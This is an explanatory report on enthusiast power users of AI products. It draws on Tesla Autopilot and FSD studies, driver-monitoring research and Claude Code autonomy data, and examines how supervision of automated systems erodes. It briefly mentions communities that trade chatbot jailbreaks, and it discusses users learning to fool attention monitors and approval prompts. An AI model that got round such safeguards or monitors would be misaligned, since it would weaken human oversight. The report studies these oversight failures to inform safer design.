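# Enthusiast power users of frontier AI products: the risks they create and what developers can learn from them

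## Who are enthusiast power users, and why treat them as a risk group?

Enthusiast power users adopt AI products early, use them heavily, test their limits by choice and often show the results in public. Examples include Tesla owners who tried self-driving software in beta, programmers and hobbyists who let AI systems run commands on their computers with few checks, and online communities that trade ways around chatbots' rules. They find faults that the maker's tests missed and teach others what a product can do. But the same habits can hurt the user or a bystander, and an audience may come to see careless use as normal.

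An outsider can check for each trait by looking at when an account was opened, how many hours it was used, what the person tried contrary to the instructions, and what videos and posts they made. "Early" means early for that particular product. The University of Wisconsin Extension notes that, for innovations in general, the same person can adopt one quickly and another slowly. Public display is common in the group but not required, so someone who adopts a product early, uses it heavily and probes it in private still belongs.

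A person can easily have one of these traits without the others. Someone who opened a ChatGPT account in its first week but has only asked it for a recipe once a month since is just an early adopter. A newcomer who spends one evening trying to make a chatbot swear and never comes back is only testing limits. People who make a living by posting publicly may also use a product lightly. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) included 17 users of *Full Self-Driving*, Tesla's partial driving automation, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must keep watching and stay responsible. One of them was a YouTuber with more than three years' experience who switched it on only 25 to 49% of the time.

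Heavy use has become a weak sign of enthusiasm. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software professionals about AI assistants for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 14 of them used such tools daily as part of the job. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports polling in which the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Intensive use is still concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours that workers said AI saved them, while 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. But the savings rose with education, income and seniority, which suggests that many of these workers are well-placed professionals and not necessarily tinkerers.

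### Neighbouring groups

Enthusiasts differ from novices in intention rather than skill. They go looking for a product's limits, whereas novices meet them by accident and may well give up there. One person can be both, such as a keen owner of a home AI system who knows nothing about network security. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding tool, and rates expertise task by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5 to 7%.

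Paid testers probe the same limits as enthusiasts, but they work under contract, usually with an agreed scope and a duty to report what they find. Criminals want what the safeguard blocks and have good reason to keep their methods quiet. People who rely heavily on companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, may spend more hours with a product than enthusiasts do, but they seek company, and the main worry is dependence. These groups are not fully separate, since a criminal can use a trick that an enthusiast published for fun. Judging whether enthusiasts do more damage than the other groups would require separate evidence.

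### The limits that these users test

An *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The important limits on agents concern approval. Before acting, an agent may show a *permission prompt*, a request for the user's approval. Salerno and colleagues point out that coding agents choose many of their commands during a task, so the user has to judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task. *Auto-approve*, which users also call "YOLO mode", is a setting that lets the agent act without these prompts. Claude Code asks for manual approval of each action by default, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so its users have to choose to turn on auto-approve. Many presumably do so to save time and have no interest in finding out where the agent fails.

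A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. One of those safeguards is often a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters (the numbers that training produces) are available to the public. The developer cannot monitor what people do with a model they run themselves, or stop them by closing an account.

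### Rogers: who goes first, and whom others follow

Two bodies of theory about new products, both older than modern AI, are relevant to what these people do. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the communication scholar Everett Rogers (1983) drew on thousands of publications about how farmers, doctors and villagers took up new practices. He defined innovativeness as how early a person adopts new ideas relative to other members of the same social system. Adoption over time tends to follow a bell curve, which Rogers divided by standard deviations from the average adoption date. *Innovators*, about the first 2.5%, adopt more than two standard deviations before the average. *Early adopters*, the next 13.5%, adopt between one and two standard deviations before it. The rest are an early majority of 34%, a late majority of 34% and a final 16%, whom Rogers called laggards. These categories are ideal types,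 with no sharp breaks between them in reality.

Innovators are a far wider group than enthusiast power users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). If they were the whole eventual market, 20 million of them would be innovators, and most of those surely never tried to break anything.

Rogers describes innovators as venturesome almost to the point of obsession, and says they need money to absorb the losses when a new idea fails, as some inevitably do. This would be reassuring if it held for AI, but the losses he had in mind, such as a bad crop, fall mainly on the adopter. A car or an agent with access to shared files can harm someone who never chose to take the risk. The first users may also have less money to absorb losses than Rogers's description suggests. He discusses a theory by the anthropologist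 Frank Cancian, who argued that while an innovation is still very uncertain, people of lower-middle status adopt it more readily than those just above them because they have less to lose. Data from 49 farming systems split almost evenly, with 23 supporting the theory and 26 against it.

Rogers also distinguished adopting something first from influencing others to adopt it. Innovators often find their friends among other innovators elsewhere, and their neighbours may not respect them. Early adopters are the people others consult. They keep that standing by choosing judiciously, and they share their opinions with people much like themselves. Applied to AI products, this implies that people rarely copy whoever pulls the wildest stunt, and that a dangerous habit spreads once someone with a reputation for good sense adopts it. Rogers thought that once adoption has risen from about 10% to 20 or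 25%, probably nobody can stop it. If the same holds for a habit such as auto-approve, a developer who wants to discourage it has to act while few people have it.

### Von Hippel: users who meet a need before the market does

In Rogers's account, early users pass what they learn to their peers. In *Lead Users*, Eric von Hippel (1986) asked how manufacturers could learn it too. His starting point was that market research is difficult in fast-moving fields because most potential users lack the experience to judge a truly new product. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) restated this argument and supported it with laboratory research on problem solving. In one experiment, the solution was to bend a paper clip into a hook, and people who had just seen the clip holding papers together were much less likely to think of it. Ordinary customers are in a similar position when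 researchers ask what they will want next.

Von Hippel defines *lead users* as users who face needs that will become general in a market, but months or years before most of that market does. They also stand to benefit significantly from a solution, which gives them a reason to build one. Experience limits what they can imagine as much as it does for anyone else, but they already live under conditions that others will meet later, so a manufacturer can use them as a "need-forecasting laboratory".

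Lead users are defined relative to a particular trend, so the researcher has to name the trend first. In a trial of the method, von Hippel and Glen Urban studied software for designing printed circuit boards. Expert users told them that boards were getting denser, so they contacted about 178 users and screened for those who already designed very dense boards and wanted better tools. Buying products early was not enough to qualify. They found a distinct group among the 136 users who completed the questionnaire. In this group, 87% used surface-mounted components, which fit more onto a board, compared with 56% of the others.

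Many such users alter the product themselves. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) collects studies in which between 10% and nearly 40% of users developed or modified products, though about half of those studies did not set out to measure a representative rate. In one of them, 19% of sampled users of the security features in Apache, a widely used web server program, had modified the software to suit their needs. Users who scored higher on lead-user traits also produced innovations with wider appeal, although that result rests on 30 cases and the score explained little more than a quarter of the variation. Companies tend to miss these innovations because market researchers focus on the typical target customer. They treat lead users as "outliers of no interest", in von Hippel's words, and record a customer's complaint but not the fix the customer has already built.

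Von Hippel's lead-user theory is much less useful for understanding risk, but it can be extended. If lead users have needs now that the wider market will have later, they should also run into some of the accidents that others will have later. A fault that affects the few people who run agents all night should affect many more once that becomes common. This reasoning works best for users with a real job to do. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for amusement has no need that the market will later share and gains little from a fix. The flaw may still matter a great deal because an attacker could use it, but that is a security argument, separate from von Hippel's theory.

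### Four routes from use to consequence

Calling these people a risk group means that some outcome may be more frequent or more serious among them, but it does not settle who is at fault. Rogers warned against blaming individuals for problems caused by the system around them. That warning applies here because a company's defaults and marketing shape what its most enthusiastic customers try. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* links Tesla's well-organised owner communities to the company's emphasis on "self-driving" features.

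The first possible reason to treat enthusiasts as a risk group is that they may face a higher risk of being harmed themselves, such as through a crash, deleted work or a stolen password. Anecdotes can't establish this, because people who use a product constantly will have more accidents even if each use is no riskier. The evidence has to compare their rate of harm, per mile or per session, with the rate for other users who do similar things.

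Showing that enthusiasts harm third parties requires incident records. A useful record identifies someone who did not choose the risk, such as a cyclist or a colleague whose files the agent could reach, and shows how the user's actions caused the loss. If any customer using the default settings would have caused the same damage, the incident is evidence of a problem with the product and has little to do with enthusiasts.

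Influence on other users is harder to establish. View counts measure only exposure. A researcher would need to find that people changed their own use after seeing a demonstration, preferably by comparing them with a similar group who had not seen it. Sociologists call one version of this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept an unsafe practice because it has not yet led to disaster.

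The remaining route is a benefit, in that power users give developers information. Good evidence of this is a dated record showing that a user reported a fault the developer did not know about and that the developer changed something as a result. The evidence is stronger if ordinary users later run into the same fault, as lead-user theory predicts.

A single episode can involve several routes. Von Hippel describes windsurfers in Hawaii in the late 1970s who competed to jump higher off the waves, but came off their boards in mid-air and hurt their feet and legs. One of them, Larry Stanley, remembered a small experimental board with footstraps and tried it for jumping. Within a day or two, various boards in a group of about ten friends had straps. Imitation spread the straps, as it had presumably helped to spread the injuries. By 1998, a large fraction of the boards on sale included features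 that such users had devised.

### What researchers measure instead

Few studies sample enthusiasts directly. Nobody keeps a register of people who test limits for pleasure, so researchers study overlapping groups that they can count. Each of these stand-ins captures one or two of the four traits, and a result for one may not hold for another.

Companies usually identify power users in their data by account age. Anthropic tracked how behaviour in Claude Code changes with the number of sessions a person has completed, but included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, which leaves out the product's first users. Data on experienced users also leaves out people who quit early, such as someone whose agent wrecked a project in the second week. Those who stayed may therefore look more careful, or luckier, than the people who started out with them.

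Power users can also be defined by how much they use a product. OpenAI defines one as someone at the 95th percentile of Plus subscribers, measured by how much reasoning the model does for them. That person uses seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. The comparison leaves out customers on the more expensive Pro plan, whom OpenAI counts among its most advanced, and doesn't measure whether people test limits or post results. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber, so the company's own staff use much more than its power users do.

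Researchers outside the companies tend to recruit from beta programmes and social media. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reanalyses interviews with 103 members of Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta programme. The interviewers had found these drivers through social media, and 99 of the interviews were usable. Beta membership is a fair sign of early adoption, but recruiting through social media favours drivers who like to talk about their cars and misses those who test the system privately.

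The same tilt is stronger in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of people whose AI agents post on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The researchers began with 2,525 pairs of agents and users, contacted the owners through linked X accounts or other public contact details, and completed 11 interviews. All 11 interviewees had configured an agent themselves and put it on a public platform, so they are good sources on how people experiment with agents and show them off, but we can't tell from them how common either habit is.

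## What did the first users of Tesla's self-driving features do, and what restrained them?

Tesla has offered two systems that partially automate driving. The older one, Autopilot, is designed for highways and keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also works on ordinary streets, where it can make turns, change lanes and follow a route. Despite FSD's name, engineers class both systems as Level 2, on a scale where Level 5 means a car that never needs a human driver.

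In October 2020 Tesla began giving some customers an unfinished test version, or beta, of Full Self-Driving (FSD). About 160,000 people had access, according to *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Before giving them access, Tesla emailed these drivers to warn that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". It told them to keep their hands on the wheel and made every driver responsible for staying alert. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) reprints the email.

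### Customers as test drivers

Tesla used fans and investors to test its self-driving beta on public roads, according to Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*. Nearly all the experimental cars that other companies tested on public roads had paid, trained safety drivers. The first Tesla testers could not apply and were chosen by undisclosed criteria. They seem to have been investors, presidents of owners' clubs or people who had publicly professed their loyalty. Most posted referral links that could earn them perks such as free charging. They signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from talking to the media about the beta and encouraged them to be selective about the videos they shared.

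Trained drivers can still stop paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and the safety driver's inattention, faulty software and a bad company culture all contributed. But an employer can set its drivers' hours and supervise them at work, while Tesla had much less control over its customers.

One of the testers, the YouTuber Galileo Russell, filmed his car in 2021 on the streets beneath Seattle's monorail to test how it handled the supports in the road. The car unexpectedly swerved into a right turn, towards people on a crossing, and Russell braked and took the wheel in time. The pedestrians had not agreed to take part in a test. After a critic's clip of the moment spread online, Russell deleted the video and said he would be more selective. Another tester said that at least 90% of his testing time never appeared in a video because publishing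 it would be too much work. The public record of the beta is therefore a small sample that the testers chose themselves.

From what Vice could see, the testers were fairly good safety drivers. They kept their hands near the wheel and stepped in quickly, probably because the software failed so often that they had to. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated machines, told the magazine that such systems become most dangerous when people start to trust them.

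### The same drivers with two systems

The 103 interviews mentioned earlier, by researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, are relevant to that warning because most of the drivers used one system they trusted and another that many of them did not. Nordhoff and colleagues found the drivers through owners' forums and social media, and interviewed them by video call between February and June 2022, for 78 minutes on average. Of these drivers, 82% had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot. The drivers were mostly men (91%), with an average age of 43, and 30% were engineers. On average they had used Autopilot for more than two years and FSD Beta for eight months.

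The interviewers asked about the benefits and risks of each system. They also asked where drivers put their hands, eyes and feet, whether they stayed ready to take over, and whether their habits had changed. One researcher sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each.

| What drivers described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with one hand on the wheel | 63 | 31 |
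| Using the system on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 | none counted |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | none counted |
| Relying on the system too much | 22 | none counted |
| Taking both hands off for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |
| Letting their mind wander, or falling asleep | 15 | none counted |

These figures count the drivers who mentioned a behavior, so they don't measure how common it was. They leave out drivers who did it but didn't mention it, and some of the 46 may have been talking about the risk of looking away rather than admitting to it. The study also uses the product names loosely. One driver spoke of nodding off on an empty highway while "using FSD", but the study reports this under Autopilot.

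Even so, the two columns differ sharply. FSD Beta made so many mistakes that 25 people said it added to their workload and 19 said it made driving more stressful. One of them took control 43 times on an 11-mile round trip to work. Drivers compared using it to babysitting, and said they gripped the wheel and kept a foot ready. Many of the same people relaxed with Autopilot. This counts against any theory that attributes careless use to an enthusiast's character, since the same people behaved differently with the two systems. But they used Autopilot mostly on highways, which are simpler and duller than city streets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a reliable system from that of an easy road.

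Some of the accounts are alarming. One driver claimed to have gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another worked on a laptop on a country road until the car entered a small town too fast and a police officer stopped it. A third said that Autopilot was useful after "a few too many drinks". Some of the 21 who drove with both hands off had deliberately fooled the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Others had misunderstood the product. One driver, for example, used Autopilot on city streets at first without realising that it was meant for highways. The researchers did not systematically determine how much of the misuse was deliberate.

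Many drivers said they were cautious at first and became more relaxed over months of uneventful driving. They moved their feet away from the pedals, rested one hand at the bottom of the wheel and looked away for longer on roads they knew. A fright could reverse this, at least for a while. One driver, who had at first trusted Autopilot too much, hit some debris and realised, "I actually have to pay attention." Not all of the distraction was due to the system. One driver who answered emails while driving admitted to having read a whole newspaper on a phone in an ordinary Honda.

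Drivers also reported benefits from Autopilot: 73 said driving took less effort, 33 said it was less stressful, and 15 said they drove less aggressively. But 44 said they took more long trips or used Autopilot on long trips, including one who drove for 18 to 20 hours and felt wide awake on arrival. Even if each mile became safer, extra miles and journeys too long for anyone to stay alert could offset some of that gain.

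Nine people chose routes to test FSD Beta. One had an app that shuffled a couple of hundred local addresses, and spent evenings driving between them to look for situations the car could not handle. A developer would hope for this kind of testing from a power user, and it happened with FSD Beta, the system that people watched closely.

### Why they trusted Autopilot too much

*I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) analysed other questions from the same interviews and concluded that a correct understanding of the system did not prevent people from misusing it. Of the drivers, 79% knew that Autopilot does not make a car autonomous, and 90% knew that they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Yet 93% trusted it, 55% of them "a lot", and three-quarters agreed that it had no safety issues. Only 42% trusted FSD Beta, and 36% distrusted it.

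Drivers trusted Autopilot mainly because it kept working. They said they had learned what to expect of it, and each uneventful trip made the next lapse in attention feel safer. Many also thought of it as a second set of eyes, which is reasonable for a safety feature, but this tempted them to rely on it when they were tired or distracted and least able to supervise it. Older drivers and people with poor eyesight said they felt safer with the system on than when driving themselves.

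Tesla contributed to the problem. Some drivers said the product names had misled them, and others said they had received too little training when they picked up the car. Online videos gave some viewers a realistic picture of the system's faults but made others overconfident.

Thrill-seeking seems to have mattered less to these enthusiasts than one might expect. In an automated count of words that occurred close together, terms for trust appeared near terms for sensation-seeking 4 times and near terms for understanding the system 180 times. The method is crude because it counts ordinary words such as "highway" as signs of understanding. A few people did enjoy the danger. One let the car drive a winding road notorious for accidents and called it exciting.

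### Switching it off

Enthusiasts sometimes chose to drive without the software. Nordhoff and De Winter asked the same 103 drivers when they turned it off (*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, 2023). Many did so before the car had done anything wrong, because they expected it to fail at a left turn across traffic, in heavy rain or on a road they did not know. Some stopped using FSD Beta when they were tired, since they found supervising it harder than driving. One driver stopped using the feature for about a month after the car braked suddenly for no visible reason. Others tried each new release on the same stretch of road and, if it did badly, waited for the next one.

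Other people also restrained drivers. Drivers turned the software off when passengers were uncomfortable or when drivers behind them might get angry, and several were embarrassed by how the car behaved. One saw a woman with a dog at a corner and turned the software off, mainly to avoid making a stupid-looking turn in front of her. But an audience did not always make people careful. Another driver recalled that the car "tried to kill us a couple times" while they were showing it to friends and family.

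Distrust therefore restrained drivers, but it depended on faults they could see. That distrust would weaken as the software improved, even if the remaining faults were just as dangerous.

All this evidence comes from volunteers, most of them in a programme whose members Tesla chose. Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers were more enthusiastic and outspoken than the general population, and perhaps more willing to take risks. Some may have hidden their worst habits, and others may have exaggerated. The interviews show that certain kinds of misuse happened and offer good clues about why. They don't show how common misuse was or whether these drivers crashed more often, and they included no comparison group of less enthusiastic owners.

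### Entry by Safety Score

In September 2021 Tesla opened the beta to owners who requested it and drove well enough. It judged their driving by a Safety Score from 0 to 100, based on forward collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and the number of times Autopilot had shut off because the driver was not paying attention. Casner thought this more sensible than picking fans, because the measures are known signs of good and bad driving. But he pointed out that anyone can drive well for a short time to pass a test.

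Vice reported that within 48 hours, owners were tweeting about how they gamed the score. Some drove round and round the block to build up good miles, and some avoided braking for cyclists. The second trick raised the score by making the driving more dangerous. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* describes owners straining for a perfect score too, but speculates that Tesla was also using the score to find patient people who would put up with a slow and hesitant car.

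The score's more basic weakness was that four of its five measures concerned how smoothly someone drove, which is a different skill from supervising a machine for hours. Most of the Delft interviewees had passed Tesla's selection, by invitation or by score, and many of them still described misusing Autopilot.

### Attention warnings

Once a driver has access, the car has to check that they are paying attention. The best evidence on how people respond to these checks is *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. The researchers lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people for a month and recorded them on video. None had used partial automation before, and all received about an hour and a half of training. The sample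 is small, but unlike the Delft interviews, the study did not draw on established fans or rely on people's own accounts of what they did.

Autopilot monitored attention by detecting whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. It then added sounds and, as a last resort, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, and 98% of these went no further than the message and light.

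Drivers learned the system's timing and answered its alerts sooner. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of alerts that ended at the first stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. But the videos showed that around the alerts, drivers were looking away more, doing more things unrelated to driving, and taking both hands off the wheel more often. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if you train people to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that.

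The sensor also gave many false alarms. In about half of the first-stage alerts for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. With so many false alarms, drivers learn to do what stops the alerts, which they can do without watching the road.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall may largely reflect how that person learned. Two of the other drivers had one lockout each, and both tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which regular users of such systems found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. Lockouts therefore have some deterrent effect, though the study is too small to measure how much.

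IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also reports the problem among 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unaided. The researchers split them into three groups according to the software in the car. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the most recent software and attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. That group also did more highway driving than the first group, so the researchers could not say what effect the new software had.

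IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study with the same pattern. According to CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020), 10 volunteers had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and another 10 also had help with steering. Both groups were equally attentive at the start, but the drivers with steering help became less attentive as they got used to it.

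However, when researchers tested whether drivers noticed a toy bear during a drive, people already familiar with partial automation did best with the system on, while newcomers did worst with it on, InsideEVs reports. Experience may free up attention for the surroundings, as 47 of the Delft interviewees said it did for them. Both results could be true, because experienced users can notice more while looking at the road and still spend more time looking away from it.

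### Cameras and suspensions

Drivers should find it harder to get around a camera that tracks their eyes than a sensor in the steering wheel. The cars in the Model 3 study had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. In the Delft interviews, one driver admitted to writing an entire email in a Tesla that did not use its camera for monitoring, and said this was impossible in their other Tesla, which did. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker took such remarks to mean that camera monitoring reduced complacency. But the remarks are a few drivers' own accounts, and the study did not compare matched drivers with and without camera monitoring.

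Camera monitoring can also be wrong. A driver in sunglasses got a warning because the system could not detect where they were looking. Another complained to Nordhoff and De Winter that warnings for looking at a phone were sometimes wrong. These warnings led to "strikes", and this driver had two out of what they understood to be a limit of five. "I didn't buy a car to get a strike out," they said. A suspension affects even people who ignore warnings, and it lasts beyond the current trip. But each false strike also gives an owner a reason to resent the monitoring and look for a way round it.

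Nordhoff and colleagues argued that education would not be enough and that systems may have to switch off for a set period as a penalty for misuse. That seems right for drivers who know the rules and break them. If drivers misunderstand where the system works, it would be better to prevent them from switching it on anywhere else.

### The recall and the investigations that followed

Until December 2023, Tesla largely chose these restraints itself. That month it recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

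When NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On the same day it announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had kept crashing. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part, which made it unlikely to restrain careless drivers.

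The regulator then investigated how FSD itself drives. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) covers two of these investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA opened one into about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another into 2.88 million cars, based on 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. By then the software was in millions of cars, so these reports are weak evidence about enthusiasts in particular.

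### FSD v14 and growing complacency

Casner's worry about trust looks well founded in 2026. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it's making me dangerously complacent*, Fred Lambert, who has reviewed every version of Autopilot and FSD for more than a decade, says he now often travels hundreds of miles without intervening. He has spent years telling readers to stay alert, but finds it increasingly hard to do so himself. Data he cites suggest the car can go a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions. He also describes a crash involving Raffi Krikorian, a former head of Uber's self-driving division, who could not recover in time when FSD went off course in a turn.

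These are two people's experiences, but they fit the Delft results closely. The drivers in 2022 stayed alert with FSD because it performed poorly and relaxed with Autopilot because it performed well, and FSD now performs well too. Expertise did not protect either man, just as knowing the rules had not protected the Delft drivers.

Electrek accuses Tesla of making matters worse by loosening its driver monitoring and advertising FSD as a chauffeur. Tesla's X account promoted the story of a 71-year-old with failing eyesight who bought a Tesla for FSD. When someone asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using FSD, he said they could, depending on the surrounding traffic. Tesla's terms still require drivers to supervise it fully. An owner who takes such posts seriously may end up driving like the most careless early testers without meaning to test anything.

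Fatal crashes have continued. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports a crash that killed a resident, after which the driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a collision that killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in federal records. In several of these cases, Tesla's reports confirm that a system was on, but redactions keep outsiders from telling whether the software caused the crash, whether the driver was watching, or whether the driver was an enthusiast.

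### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that FSD makes driving safer overall. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for approval in Europe, covers nearly 2 billion miles that customers drove with FSD in 2025. It compares them with miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Depending on the type of road, the rate of major collisions was 40 to 69% lower with FSD, and the rate of minor collisions 48 to 59% lower.

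A common objection to such figures is that people use automation mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, which adjusted for freeway driving and found that partially automated cars had a crash rate only 10% lower than that of cars with simpler assistance. Tesla's newer comparison partly addresses this objection by separating highways, arterial roads and local streets.

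Tesla acknowledges that the figures take no account of weather, time of day, traffic density or how difficult the manoeuvres were, and it warns against reading them as proof of cause and effect. In the interviews about switching off FSD, drivers described taking over in heavy rain, in dense traffic and on unfamiliar roads. If drivers still do this, the hardest miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison. The size of this bias is unknown, and v14 drivers may switch off much less than the beta testers did. The figures also describe the car and its driver together, so the crashes that an attentive driver prevented count in FSD's favour.

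Tesla's evidence that drivers pay attention has a similar weakness. Drivers had received a monitoring warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America, which the company calls high attentiveness. But drivers in the Model 3 study learned to avoid the more serious warnings while paying less attention to the road. That study involved a wheel sensor, and drivers may find it harder to fool a camera. Even so, a low number of warnings shows only that drivers met the monitor's standard. Tesla also wants European regulators to rely on this evidence and let FSD start manoeuvres regardless of warnings or the driver's detected state, which would remove a restraint.

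None of these figures separate early, heavy users from everyone else. FSD could reduce crashes on average while a minority of overconfident drivers crashed more, and a fleet-wide rate would not show that increase.

### From cars to AI agents

A permission prompt from an AI agent, like a nudge-the-wheel message, is meant to check that a person is supervising, but a quick gesture is enough to pass. The Model 3 drivers learned to nudge the wheel at the right moment and carry on with something else, and users can surely learn to click "approve" in the same way. The developer would then see quick responses and few complaints while supervision got worse. Separate evidence addresses whether people who use coding agents do become less watchful.

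Reliability should make users of AI agents complacent too. Users will stay alert if an agent breaks something every hour, but may stop checking its work after weeks without a problem. The dangerous time may therefore come after the product has improved, when its most experienced users are recommending it to others. Warning them that agents make mistakes will probably not be enough, since many Tesla drivers knew the rules and didn't follow them.

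How easy it is to step in also matters. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of cars from several makers. Owners whose systems stayed on while they adjusted the steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when the road ahead looked worrying. One plausible reason is that people hesitate to step in if they have to restart the system each time. By analogy, users may correct an AI agent more readily if they can change one step without abandoning the whole task. However, the survey only measured what drivers said they would do, and it did not study AI agents.

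The biggest difference between supervising a car and supervising an agent is time. A driver may have only a second or two to react, but an agent can usually stop and wait an hour for an answer. Its developer can also run it in a sandbox or keep copies of the files it changes, so that mistakes can be reversed. Constant attention therefore matters less for agents than for cars, except when an agent does something that can't be undone, such as sending a message or making a payment.

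Fear also restrains users of AI agents less. FSD Beta testers gripped the wheel partly because a crash could hurt them. Someone whose agent deletes a colleague's work is in no physical danger, so even a visibly unreliable agent may not make its user as careful as an unreliable car made its driver.

Finally, Tesla can update, monitor or lock any car it has sold that is still connected. An AI company can do something similar with accounts on its own service, but it can't suspend someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer. There is also no camera monitoring that person, who may have started the agent so that they could leave the room.

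## Do experienced users supervise coding agents less, and what goes wrong?

Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom than newcomers do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic found both patterns in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, the most direct evidence so far on whether people relax with a coding agent as Tesla drivers relaxed with Autopilot. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn starts when the agent gets an instruction and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

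The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump with each new release. Anthropic therefore suggested that power users were building up trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product also improved.

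Ordinary use hardly changed over the same months. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th stayed flat. A trend in the longest 0.1% of turns can come from a fairly small number of people, and it changes when the mix of users changes. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month and many people presumably returned from holiday projects to their jobs. The length of a 45-minute turn also doesn't show whether the user was watching.

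### Less oversight, or a different kind?

Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Newcomers approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The company suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts for when to intervene.

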